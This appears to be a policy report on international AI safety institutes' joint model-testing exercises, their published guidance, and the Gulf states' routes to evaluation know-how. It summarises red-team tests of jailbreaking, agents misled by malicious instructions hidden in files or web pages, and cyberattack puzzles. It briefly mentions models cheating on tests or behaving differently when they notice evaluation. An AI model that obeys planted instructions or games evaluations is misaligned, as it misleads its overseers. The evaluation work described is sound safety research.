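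The US institute ran MMMLU alone. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had written its worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. MMMLU's 14 languages include Arabic (Makaryan, *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages*, 2024; VentureBeat, *OpenAI tackles global language divide with massive multilingual AI dataset release*). The model therefore almost certainly answered questions in Arabic, but the network's report does not name the language or give a score for it. Even an Arabic score would not show whether the model's safeguards work in Arabic, because MMMLU tests general knowledge.

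### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise did look at safeguards. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account.

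The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore tested the two models in English and all nine other languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese. A third model graded every answer, and then people at the institutes graded those in the languages they knew.

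The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Most safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. But English did worse than the other languages on privacy.

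In the exercise, the automatic grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Its judgments differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, so the members concluded that people still had to check its work.

The other lesson is that an accurately translated prompt can still be a bad test. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by the laws that apply to Cantonese speakers in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been infringement there.

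Most of the results come from a single run, and few people graded each language, so small differences between languages mean little. The institutes put the datasets in the public repository for Moonshot, Singapore's testing software, so anyone can repeat the exercise or add a language.

### July 2025: AI agents

The third exercise was the largest. Members published it when they met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026).

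In the tests for fraud and leaks, two models acted as agents in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Their tools were simulated, so their actions could not affect the outside world. Some tasks were plainly harmful. Others were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent would read. A third kind was innocent but easy to get wrong. For example, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

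The stronger agent passed 33% to 57% of its tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one passed 14% to 35%. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, since the models in the second exercise did much better. That is plausible, but the pass rate does not measure only safety. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused to do it, and on some tasks it also failed if it could not use its tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks in English.

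In the Farsi tests, the agents often agreed to a harmful request but only partly finished it because they could not operate the translated tools. Canada's institute expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. It also found that material mixing right-to-left text with computer code was tiring for people to check. Arabic is also written from right to left, so an Arabic version of the exercise would probably have the same problem.

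Two other models graded the agents and were less reliable than the grader in the second exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average and were usually too lenient.

The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two other models on cybersecurity puzzles in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They used 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, and gave the agent ten tries at each. They then changed one setting at a time, such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it could read and write.

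Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. One model reached the limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself, so more tokens didn't help. A more capable model might use extra tokens better, so the members advise evaluators to find the point of diminishing returns before setting a limit.

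Faults in the tests had a clearer effect. The institutes found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failures on Intercode and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions referred to encrypt.txt when the file was actually encrypt.py. This mistake spoiled four of ten attempts, which a tester who looked only at the final score would have blamed on the model.

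The report's detailed analysis shows that Model E did worse at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, and that Model F was hardly affected. The list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models, and the UK institute's summary repeats the error. The advice to tune temperature separately for each model still holds.

It is also slightly unclear whether the United States took part. The report lists nine participants without it, but Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* refers to nine *other* members. The testers did use a version of Cybench that the American institute had written and published on GitHub, but they could have done that without American help.

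### June 2026: Singapore and South Korea

The two institutes wanted to look more closely at leaks in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking the agent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, handling a refund and booking a flight. The institutes agreed on the tasks and the main features of the set-up, but each built its own test environment to see whether this would change the findings.

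The institutes also fixed the main weakness of the earlier pass rate by scoring competence and safety separately. For example, an agent may have to email a colleague without revealing someone's health details. If it never sends the email, it leaks nothing, but it has not shown that it can be trusted. The institutes marked such cases as not applicable and left them out of the safety score. They also replaced vague criteria with factual ones, such as whether an email contained any API keys (codes that give a program access to a service) instead of any "sensitive information".

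None of the three agents completed every task correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but looked up more information than they needed or sent it to the wrong people. The published paper describes the method in enough detail for another institute to build something similar.

### The first best practice document

In July 2026 the network published some of these lessons as formal guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is a public manual for third-party evaluators. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says it is also meant for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

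An evaluator starts with the reason for the test, such as comparing several models or judging the risk that one could help with cyberattacks, and then defines what to measure. The ability to answer graduate-level science questions is specific enough to test, but "scientific ability" is too vague. A narrow definition also limits what the evaluator can claim from the results.

The next step is to look for an existing benchmark that fits. Members advise evaluators to read some of the questions and check whether the difficulty is right. If all the leading models score close to 100%, the benchmark cannot separate them. A published benchmark may also be in a model's training data, which would inflate the score. Evaluators should decide deliberately whether to use automatic grading, since it can lead them to measure whatever is easiest to grade. If they use it, they should compare a sample of the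 grades with human judgements.

Under the guidance on comparability, evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but they do not always have to obtain the answers in the same way. Every model should get the same prompt if the aim is to see how models respond to it, but each may need a different prompt if the aim is to find out what it can do at its best. This distinction would have helped in the first exercise.

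Finding a model's best performance takes capability elicitation, and here members warn about one mistake in particular. An evaluator who keeps improving a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score will end up with a prompt that suits those questions unusually well. The score will then be too high. Members therefore recommend dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- **Exploration:** two to five questions, to see how the model behaves
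- **Tuning:** about 70 to 80% of the questions, to improve the prompt and settings
- **Final test:** about 20 to 30%, which the evaluator does not look at until the tuning is finished

With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. This split is only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions would not need to use most of them for tuning.

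Evaluators should also record the settings, including the temperature, how much reasoning the model was allowed, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it. The provider is easy to forget, but two providers can run the same model in ways that noticeably change what it can do.

Members recommend a small trial run before the full test to catch errors. Evaluators should then keep complete logs of the model's answers and the automatic grader's decisions, along with the exact versions of the model and test code. They should label trial runs so that nobody mistakes them for results.

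Finally, someone should read the logs, because the model may have cheated by finding the answers online, or noticed that it was being tested and behaved differently. A server fault may also have hurt its performance. Comparing a few results with the developer's published scores is a quick way to catch this.

This is sound advice, and a new testing team could save months by following it. But little of it was secret. The document refers readers again and again to NIST AI 800-2, a public American draft on the same subject, and to posts by the UK institute. Its scope is also narrow. It covers automatic tests that already exist, mostly tests of capability, and leaves out how to design a test or interpret the results. It also excludes:

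- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps a person do something, such as plan an attack

The guidance therefore covers the easier part of an evaluator's job. Members say they may address these other areas in later publications.

### Open questions

The network had already published the questions it found difficult. In February 2026, AISI listed five on which members and companies had not settled:

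1. whether every test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm
2. what to prioritise when money, people and time are short
3. what to share and what to withhold
4. how flexible a standard report template should be
5. how to test a complete AI system, not just the model inside it

By July, individual members had published papers on at least three of these. France's institute wrote about priorities. According to AISI, its paper recommends starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change that decision. It then recommends running a light test first and going deeper only if that test finds something.

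Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems, including how to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic environment, and measure both the outcome and how the system reached it. It also recommended combining fixed rules, AI graders and people to mark the results. This is close to what Singapore and South Korea had just done with their agents.

Canada's institute addressed what to share. The EU AI Office also contributed a paper to the series, which seems to cover the risks a test should address. Templates remain the least settled question, though Canada's institute favours ones that allow for different kinds of test.

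These papers are members' own views. The network has not adopted them as guidance, but they give outsiders a fair idea of what the next document might contain.

### The software

Members also publish tools that put much of this into practice. The best known are Inspect, from the UK's AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore. Both send questions to a model, handle errors, record the answers and include many public benchmarks. The first joint exercise used both, partly to see how well they could work together. An evaluator who uses either tool does not have to write this code, and others can repeat the test more easily.

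The UK institute released an Engineering Playbook around the time of the Seoul meeting in July 2026. It had earlier developed HiBayES, a statistical method used in the third exercise to work out which settings affected the scores. Singapore has a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The American institute has published a template for evaluation reports and its version of Cybench.

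An outside team can use these tools to run the same kinds of tests as members. The tools don't provide the private test questions or the experience needed to notice when a result looks wrong.

### What is public and what is not

The table sorts the main kinds of material by who can get them. "Documented" means a public source describes the arrangement, and "presumed" means it is an inference from what members or outside experts have written.

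| Material | Who has it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The best practice document, the February 2026 list and members' papers | Public | Documented |
| Reports on the joint exercises | Public | Documented |
| Prompts from the February 2025 exercise | Public | Documented |
| Inspect, Moonshot and the American version of Cybench | Public | Documented |
| Code and output logs from the first exercise | Shared between the US, UK and Singapore | Documented |
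| Answers that institutes graded in the second and third exercises | Shared among participants, with samples public | Documented |
| The names behind the anonymous results | Shared among participants | Presumed |
| Drafts of the network's guidance | Shared among members | Presumed |
| Methods for breaking safeguards | Shared among some members, or held by one institute | Presumed |
| Test questions kept secret from developers | Held by one institute, or shared with a few others | Presumed |
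| Tests involving weapons or serious cyberattacks | Held by one institute, or shared between close allies | Presumed |
| Companies' unreleased models | Held by one institute or a few, by agreement with the company | Presumed |

Most of the non-public rows are presumed, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share a great deal in private or very little beyond the joint exercises. The first exercise showed that three institutes were willing to exchange code and logs from a harmless maths test on a public model, but not that they would do the same for a test on biological weapons.

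### Why evaluators withhold material

The best public account of members' thinking is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian institute wrote for the network's series. It starts from a presumption of openness and recommends that evaluators explain the purpose of a test, how they ran it, which model they tested and how uncertain the result is. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may not be better.

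The institute makes three exceptions: test sets with real instructions for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, detailed reports on how testers broke a model's safeguards, and questions that developers might train new models on. The third exception covers even harmless questions. Withholding only a few is not enough, because a developer could use the published ones to generate similar training material. The institute therefore thinks evaluators have to withhold a large share, though it does not specify how much.

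It also separates three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, and the developer may need full details to fix a problem. Trusted bodies fall between the two and could receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The institute gives the network's members as an example, but it also mentions governments and independent oversight bodies more generally, so a government outside the network could qualify if it first convinced others that it could be trusted.

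The argument for secrecy is strong for weapons and reasonable for ordinary test questions. But members agreed in February 2026 that other people should in principle be able to repeat a test, and they can't do that without the questions. For sensitive datasets, the Canadian institute suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked them, perhaps with some invented examples. This would help readers judge the design, but someone would still have to see the actual task to catch a mistake like the wrong file name in the cybersecurity exercise. Letting another institute check a secret test is therefore one of the more valuable things members could do for each other.

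Adan and colleagues looked at the same problem before the network launched. They thought institutes could safely share how they were set up, which models they thought should be tested, their testing software and their definitions of an AI incident. Much of the software has since become public. They expected institutes to be more careful about sharing elicitation techniques and the design of the systems they tested. The network has now published general advice on elicitation, so that caution probably applies mainly to the best techniques for particular models or dangerous abilities.

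Early access to models tends to stay between a company and an institute because companies give it voluntarily. A company that expected its results to reach ten governments might not agree to the test, particularly if some of those governments have competing companies at home. An institute that shared too freely could therefore lose its access. According to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, the company's partnership with the US institute let developers test a model once and share the results with other institutes "if desired", which left the choice to the developer.

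The other reason is national security, because tests for serious cyberattacks or weapons can draw on classified information. Adan and colleagues thought that institutes might best share these methods only where their governments already exchanged intelligence. On the day the United States opened the network's first meeting, NIST announced a task force led by the US institute to test models for national security risks. It included members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. The task force was purely American, and NIST did not describe any role for the network in its work.

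There is a good case for sharing at least some of these results. If only a few institutes can test unreleased models, the others need their findings to know what risks are coming, and sharing also avoids needless repetition of the same tests. Adan and colleagues suggested that the network develop secure channels for this, like those governments use to exchange intelligence about financial crime. The network has not announced any, so institutes presumably still share sensitive results case by case.

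## Other routes to evaluation knowledge

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have joined several other international forums and signed AI agreements with the United States. No public evidence shows that any of these gives them methods for testing advanced models. These forums and agreements mostly supply scientific summaries, principles or American chips. A UNESCO network offers Saudi officials training in supervising AI, and in 2024 the United States promised joint training with the UAE. These are somewhat more relevant to testing, but neither clearly covers frontier models.

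### Two scientific assessments

According to Alriyadh Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which SDAIA helped to prepare, involved representatives of more than 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, as well as specialists from universities and research centres. Two of its main messages are that science and regulation must keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that governments should invest in research that keeps AI systems under effective human oversight.

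This can help a government decide which dangers to test for. But a summary of research doesn't explain how to run the tests, and anyone can read the finished report. SDAIA's main advantage from taking part is probably meeting people who evaluate models. Its representatives can ask them questions, but those people have no obligation to share unpublished methods.

The UAE presumably contributes to the report too, since every country at Bletchley committed to nominate experts. An Emirati expert would gain much the same from it as a Saudi one.

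The UAE also has a national, Tuka Alhanai, on the UN's scientific panel on AI. Alhanai is one of two members from the Arab region, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The panel is meant to provide "independent, multidisciplinary scientific assessments" for international discussions of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It also aims to make complex findings accessible to all countries, which should help governments with few specialists.

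The ministry's account of the panel includes no plan to test models or train evaluators. Alhanai could still usefully advise the Abu Dhabi testing lab, but the UAE government could arrange that without the UN.

### Saudi Arabia at the OECD and UNESCO

Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI in February 2026. The G7 launched the partnership, the OECD hosts it, and more than 40 countries belong to it, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). SDAIA leads the kingdom's participation.

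Joining the partnership did not make Saudi Arabia a member of the network, although Sunak had named the partnership as one of the foundations of the small testing group at Bletchley. In the announcement, Saudi Arabia was promised a role in shaping AI standards but not in testing models.

Standards could still matter to evaluators. For example, governments might agree on what a developer should report about a test, and SDAIA could use that standard to judge reports from Humain or foreign companies. SDAIA would then know what a good report looks like, but might still be unable to run the test itself.

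SDAIA made an earlier, narrower agreement with the OECD in September 2024 to help it track AI incidents in Arabic. SDAIA (2024) described the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor as a record of harms from AI systems and of hazards that could lead to harm. The Middle East had little data of this kind, and SDAIA planned to work with local bodies to improve reporting.

Incident monitoring happens after people have started using a system, whereas evaluators try to find problems beforehand, but the two can support each other. If Arabic reports showed that chatbots often gave dangerous medical advice in a particular dialect, a testing team could write questions to check for it, though SDAIA would still need that team. The agreement also sends information mainly from the region to the OECD, so it does more to improve the OECD's records than to teach Saudi officials how to evaluate a model.

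SDAIA's membership of UNESCO's Global Network of AI Supervisory Bodies is more promising. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that members get specialised training and a collection of case studies and best practices. They also plan to develop shared tools and criteria for supervising AI applications in different sectors. At the first meeting, in Paris, they reviewed the training material and discussed a Dutch proposal for subgroups.

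A supervisory body checks whether organisations follow the rules on using AI. Its staff may have to decide whether a hospital has tested a diagnostic system properly, for instance, so they need to understand evaluations even if they don't run them. UNESCO's training could help with that, but it is much less likely to teach anyone how to test whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack. The members were also still reviewing the network's terms of reference at that first meeting, so it was too early to judge how useful the shared tools would be.

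### Pax Silica

The UAE's most prominent new membership is in Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. Its work covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. The UAE became the ninth signatory of the group's non-binding declaration on 14 January 2026, according to Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative*.

The group has grown quickly. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories of the declaration by August 2026 and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. Some reports treat all 35 as members, but a country could sign the statement without joining. Bahrain did so in June, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

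The UAE signed the statement too. The signatories agreed to:

- favour regulation that supports innovation
- cooperate on research into energy infrastructure and critical minerals
- widen access to computing power
- explore joint exports of AI technology

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the commitment as favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That doesn't rule out government testing, which can be voluntary, but neither report mentions a plan for it.

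Pax Silica brings the UAE together with at least seven of the network's ten members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia have signed the declaration, and the EU signed on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Emirati officials held separate talks with several of them during the June summit in Washington, including Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the EU, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

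These contacts would be a natural place to raise joint testing, but the Emirati delegation consisted of foreign ministry officials, the telecommunications regulator and companies such as G42. The ministry did not list anyone from the Cyber Security Council, which governs the testing lab. The participants were well placed to discuss chips and investment, but someone would have had to pass a request about evaluation methods to a different part of each government.

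### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The declaration is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

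Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories want to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The technology includes software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules on both.

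The word "knowledge" in the declaration might well cover methods for getting a model to reveal its full ability to attack computer networks, which the International Network's members hesitate to share. By signing, the UAE has agreed in principle to protect such material, and it could cite this commitment to members who worry about leaks. Those members would probably want to see how Emirati institutions store and control sensitive files before relying on the declaration.

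The signatories also proposed five working groups. Four would cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI across the economy, supply chains, and secure trade hubs. The fifth would cover the "security and resilience" of superintelligence, the declaration's term for the AI systems its signatories expect. Security can include testing whether an outsider could steal a model or make it ignore its safeguards, so this group is the most likely place in Pax Silica for work on evaluation. But the group was only a proposal in November, and its published description is more about protecting technology than measuring what models can do.

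Six of the ten signatories belong to the network. The other four are India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The United States and its closest technology partners are therefore willing to discuss sensitive technology with governments outside the network. This makes a general lack of trust a less plausible explanation for the UAE's continued absence, although a member could trust the UAE to guard American chips and still object to sharing tests for weapons risks with it.

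### Has Saudi Arabia joined either?

Saudi Arabia did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, and it had very probably not joined Pax Silica either. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said he had held initial discussions with Riyadh, according to Gulf News' *Major move*. Helberg pointed out that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had a substantial AI deal, and did not say whether Washington would invite Saudi Arabia to join. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported that the talks were in their "early stages".

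In June, Middle East AI News listed Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE as the Gulf signatories of the joint statement and did not mention Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia could have signed the Pax Silica declaration later in the year, but there is no public evidence that it did. Signing would have given it supply arrangements and diplomatic contacts, but not a testing programme.

### The American agreements with the UAE

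The statement that the two countries' national security advisers issued in September 2024 came closest to promising evaluation training. The White House text included joint training and workshops for AI researchers, engineers and policymakers, along with common standards and technology protection. The workshops could easily have covered model testing, but the advisers did not specify the subjects or name the US AI Safety Institute, and they left the details to a later memorandum.

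It is unclear what happened to that memorandum. An update dated August 2025 to BABL AI's *United States and United Arab Emirates Strengthen Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a blog post by an auditing firm, says the governments signed the memorandum in January 2025 and had created a council by March. The council reportedly connected the US Commerce Department and NIST with the UAE's AI office and was to develop shared standards for safety testing. Such a council would be the UAE's best official route to evaluation knowledge, because NIST houses the American member of the network. But neither government appears to have announced one, so the claim is too weak to rely on.

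In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced an agreement on AI infrastructure and investment. The US Department of Commerce's summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, describes a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. The governments also promise to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to set up a working group to monitor progress. The data centre must meet American security standards, and the governments plan other efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". The summary contains no clause on testing models or on cooperation with the American institute.

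*The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, presents the agreement more broadly, as a benchmark for securing AI models as well as chips and data. Securing a model usually means preventing theft or unauthorised access, and a model protected in this way can still be dangerous when an authorised customer uses it.

G42's monitoring system, the Common Operating Picture, also protects technology without testing models. G42 is piloting it to give American partners a live view of the US-made AI chips in its data centres. The system uses cryptography to track the work that runs on the chips and to check that only authorised users have access. It also draws on NIST's cybersecurity standards, according to Middle East AI News. It might show that an approved customer had run a model on a certain day, but not whether that model could help the customer write malicious software. The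 information also goes from Abu Dhabi to Washington, so the system does not bring the UAE government knowledge from the US.

A 2024 agreement between G42 and Microsoft is a possible exception. The two companies developed it in consultation with both governments, and the embassy says it sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI". The responsible AI standards could include model evaluations, which Microsoft knows how to run, but the embassy does not explain what those standards require. Any knowledge Microsoft passed on would go to G42 first, and the agreement is not known to require G42 to share it with the Abu Dhabi lab.

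The official list of what the partnership has delivered is mostly hardware and money. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026), an article by the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, mentions the arrival of advanced chips in May 2026, the Abu Dhabi campus, and Emirati investments in Anthropic and xAI. The article also reports that the UAE's president has set a target of running half of federal government operations with AI agents within two years. This target gives the country a good reason to want evaluation methods, since the network's own exercises showed that agents are difficult to test.

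In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more favourable category for export controls, which the embassy describes as recognition of a highly trusted technology partner. Earlier US worries about technology reaching China through the UAE should therefore be a smaller obstacle. The UAE would have a much stronger case for a bilateral testing arrangement than it had when the network began.

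### The American agreements with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia reached its main AI agreements during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that a memorandum on AI gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. When Kelley asked for more details, the White House said none were available (*U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*).

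The next day the two foreign ministers signed a Strategic AI Partnership. It covers advanced chips, AI applications, infrastructure, investment and "building national capabilities", according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*. That last phrase could include a team that tests models, but it could just as easily mean training programmers or data centre staff. The rest of the joint statement is about economic growth.

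These are summaries, and the full agreements may include more. But both governments had good reason to publicise any safety cooperation they had agreed on, as the UAE and the United States did in 2024. The omission is therefore reasonable evidence that testing was not an important part of the Saudi deals.

The most concrete result was permission to buy chips. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* reports that the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". More chips could help Humain run large evaluations, but they don't help anyone decide what to test or notice that a result is wrong.

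The White House fact sheet also contains a clause about cars that could be a useful precedent. Saudi Arabia agreed to recognise vehicles that comply with American safety standards as meeting its own requirements. It could similarly agree to accept American evaluations of American AI models. Saudi regulators would then avoid repeating expensive work, but they would remain dependent on American testers.

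SDAIA signed seven agreements of its own with American technology companies during the visit. Arab News' *SDAIA signs seven major US technology partnerships* (2025) says SDAIA wanted to speed up the kingdom's digital transformation and expand its AI capabilities. A developer could teach SDAIA a great deal about testing, but would also have a commercial interest in how the Saudi government judged its products.

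No UK agreement with either state appears to provide for model testing or work with AISI. This gap is notable because the UK coordinates the network and its institute publishes some of the most widely used testing software. A bilateral arrangement with AISI would be more relevant to evaluation than anything in the two states' known agreements with the United States.

### G42 and the Open Secure AI Alliance

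In July 2026, G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, started by Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential". Joining fits the UAE's record of releasing open models, and the alliance's name suggests an interest in making such models secure.

Companies that work on open models could usefully share ways to test them, since they would have fewer secrets to protect than developers of closed models and each would benefit if another found a weakness first. It is unclear whether the alliance does this. G42, not the UAE government, is also the member, so the Abu Dhabi lab would benefit only if the alliance published its methods or G42 passed them on.

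### What each route supplies

"None known" in the table means that no public description of the route includes methods for testing advanced models. Private exchanges may go further.

| Route | Known participant | What it supplies | Methods for testing advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Saudi Arabia, and presumably the UAE | A scientific summary and contact with experts | Only what the public report contains |
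| UN scientific panel | An Emirati expert | Independent scientific assessments | None known |
| Global Partnership on AI | Saudi Arabia | A role in discussions of standards | None known |
| OECD agreement on AI incidents | Saudi Arabia | Arabic data on harms and hazards | None; it could suggest what to test |
| UNESCO's supervisory network | Saudi Arabia | Training, case studies and planned shared tools | Possible, but probably for ordinary applications |
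| Pax Silica and its AI statement | UAE | Supply chain cooperation and contact with network members | None known |
| San Francisco Declaration | UAE | Shared rules for protecting technology | None known; a proposed security group might cover some |
| US–UAE statement, 2024 | UAE | Planned joint training and common standards | Possible, but with no known result |
| US–UAE partnership, 2025 | UAE | Data centres, investment and security requirements | None known |
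| US–Saudi agreements, 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Access to chips and American AI systems | None known |
| G42's agreement with Microsoft | G42 | Standards on security and responsible AI | Possible, but for the company |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | G42 | Contact with other companies working on open models | Unclear |

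## What staying outside costs

The UAE and Saudi Arabia miss very little written material by staying outside the network. They do miss the experience of testing models alongside other governments and a say in which risks and languages the members test. Membership might also bring recognition of a country's own results and early warning about dangerous models, but both benefits depend mainly on how the network develops.

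### An argument in four premises

The argument that absence is costly runs as follows:

1. The network produces useful knowledge about how to evaluate AI models.
2. Governments outside it do not get that knowledge, or get it late.
3. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would use the knowledge if they had it.
4. Nothing else supplies it.

A sceptic could question how useful the knowledge is, because members have often confirmed what evaluators already believed. Seah and colleagues call it a "common understanding" that AI graders do worse than people and tend to be too lenient. Vij and colleagues use the same phrase for the view that safeguards are weaker in languages other than English.

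But it takes practice to turn a general warning into a test that works. In the July 2025 exercise, the AI graders' instructions originally listed only the ways an agent could fail, and the graders marked some successful runs as failures. The members rewrote the instructions to define success as well. They also kept the AI's verdicts off the human graders' sheets, because participants in the previous exercise had asked for this. These lessons are small and mostly unsurprising, but they are useful because a new team would probably make the same mistakes.

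The claim that outsiders do not get this knowledge is the weakest of the four, since both lessons come from a public report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guidance for businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it." Outsiders sometimes have to wait. Members published a summary of their multilingual exercise in February 2025, and Seah and colleagues date the full report to June, but four months is a short delay for work on methods.

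The meetings are partly open to non-members. According to NIST, representatives of industry and other technical organisations joined the members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST also invited public comments on its draft about automated testing, which became the main basis for the network's guidance. SDAIA or the Abu Dhabi lab could have commented on that draft.

The most sensitive results probably do not circulate even among members, and CSIS warned that the law might bar some institutes from sharing any sensitive information about models. Since the ordinary material reaches everyone, outsiders mainly miss the drafts, the code and logs that participants exchange, and the discussions about difficult cases. These are a small part of the network's knowledge.

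One objection is that the two states might not use what they got from the network, since a government without a testing team can do little with a log file or a set of test questions. The objection is serious for Saudi Arabia, which has not announced such a team, and weaker for the UAE, which has a lab and plans to run much of its government with AI agents.

A government can borrow a team, however. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for the multilingual exercise. Saudi Arabia could do the same with its universities. The risk is that the researchers return to their own work afterwards, leaving the government with the report but without their skills.

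The remaining premise is that nothing else supplies the knowledge. None of the forums the two states have joined is known to supply it, but much of it is in the open literature. For the kinds of test that its guidance leaves out, the network refers readers to outside organisations, such as METR for testing agents and RAND for studies of how much a model helps people. Singapore and South Korea have also shown that two institutes can run a joint exercise on their own. A bilateral arrangement with one experienced institute could therefore replace most of what membership offers. Neither Gulf state is known to have such an arrangement, so the premise is true at present, but either government could seek one without joining the network.

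Members also have to put staff time and possibly money into collaboration, as CSIS points out, but the argument leaves this out. The first joint exercise required weekly meetings, and in the July 2025 exercise, an institute that took on one language had to grade 312 agent runs (156 tasks for each of two agents). A lab with only a few evaluators would have to take them off other work, such as certifying systems its own government wants to use.

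The two states are therefore losing some practice and influence, but they can still learn how to test a model.

### What members have gained

The most systematic evidence comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the reports on the three joint exercises and records what each institute did. Its main distinction is between authority over a test's design, such as its tasks and scoring, and control of what the test runs on, such as computing power and access to the models.

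| Institutes | Exercises in which they ran models | Exercises they led, at least in part | Exercises in which they led or designed something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | All three | All three | All three |
| Australia | Two | None | Two |
| France | One | None | Two |
| Japan and the United States | One | One | One |
| South Korea | One | None | One |
| EU AI Office | One | None | None |
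| Kenya | None | None | One |
| Canada | None | None | None |

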